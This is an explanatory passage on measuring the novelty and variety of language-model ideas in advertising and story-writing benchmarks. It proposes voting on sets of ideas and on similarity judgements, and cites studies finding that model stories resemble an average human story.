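Comparing an idea with common answers to the same brief avoids some of these problems. Luo and colleagues do this with checklists of recurring images, and they found that models with useful ideas don't always have novel ones. Grok 4.3 scored well above average for usefulness but slightly below average for novelty, while Kimi K2.6 scored highest for novelty. But their ranking uses one answer from each model per brief, so a model could do well by giving the same unusual answer every time.

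### Voting on sets of ideas

The most direct way to include variety in a ranking is to show voters several ideas from each model. For an advertising benchmark, a voter could see five ideas from model A beside five from model B, all for the same brief and in random order.

The question voters are asked would matter even more than usual. "Which set contains the idea you would most like to develop?" suits an agency that will keep only one idea, since it favours a model with one brilliant idea and four poor ones. If a team wants several starting points, a better question is "Which set would you take to a first meeting?", which favours a model with five decent ideas that don't overlap.

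Organisers could also divide the work between two panels. The first would choose the best of each model's five ideas, and the second would vote between the chosen ideas without seeing the rest. This would test whether people can recognise a good idea among weaker ones, and whether others agree with their choice. It resembles how agencies work, since a creative director usually picks an idea before a client sees it.

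Votes on the best of five ideas should separate models more clearly, because the best of a set depends less on luck than a single idea does. If two models are equally varied and one wins 60% of single comparisons, it should win about 65% when each enters its best of five. Detecting the better model's lead would then take about 85 votes instead of 190, but people would still have more to read overall because each vote would involve ten ideas instead of two.

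People can also vote on how similar stories are. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed people a story and asked which of two others had a plot closer to it. All three stories answered the same prompt from a Reddit writing forum. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a human and a different model, people picked the other model's story 91% of the time. Two people judged each of 100 such sets, and they agreed on 86%.

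D K and Hatzel used an automatic method that agreed with people on 82% of these judgements to compare many more stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When a human story was the reference, the method chose another human's story over a model's only 31% of the time. They suggest that leading models write something close to an average human story, which resembles many people's stories but lacks the differences between them. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to help.

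The same ballot would work for advertising. Voters would read an idea from model A and say whether a second idea from A or one from B was closer to it. If they nearly always chose A's, that would suggest A was repeating itself. The result would depend on which rivals took part, so organisers would also need a measure of each model on its own. They could ask a few professionals to group each model's ten ideas, putting together those that amount to the same campaign, and then count the groups.

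Bhat and colleagues already have 48,000 answers, ten from each of 16 models to each of 300 briefs, so they could try any of these votes without generating new answers.
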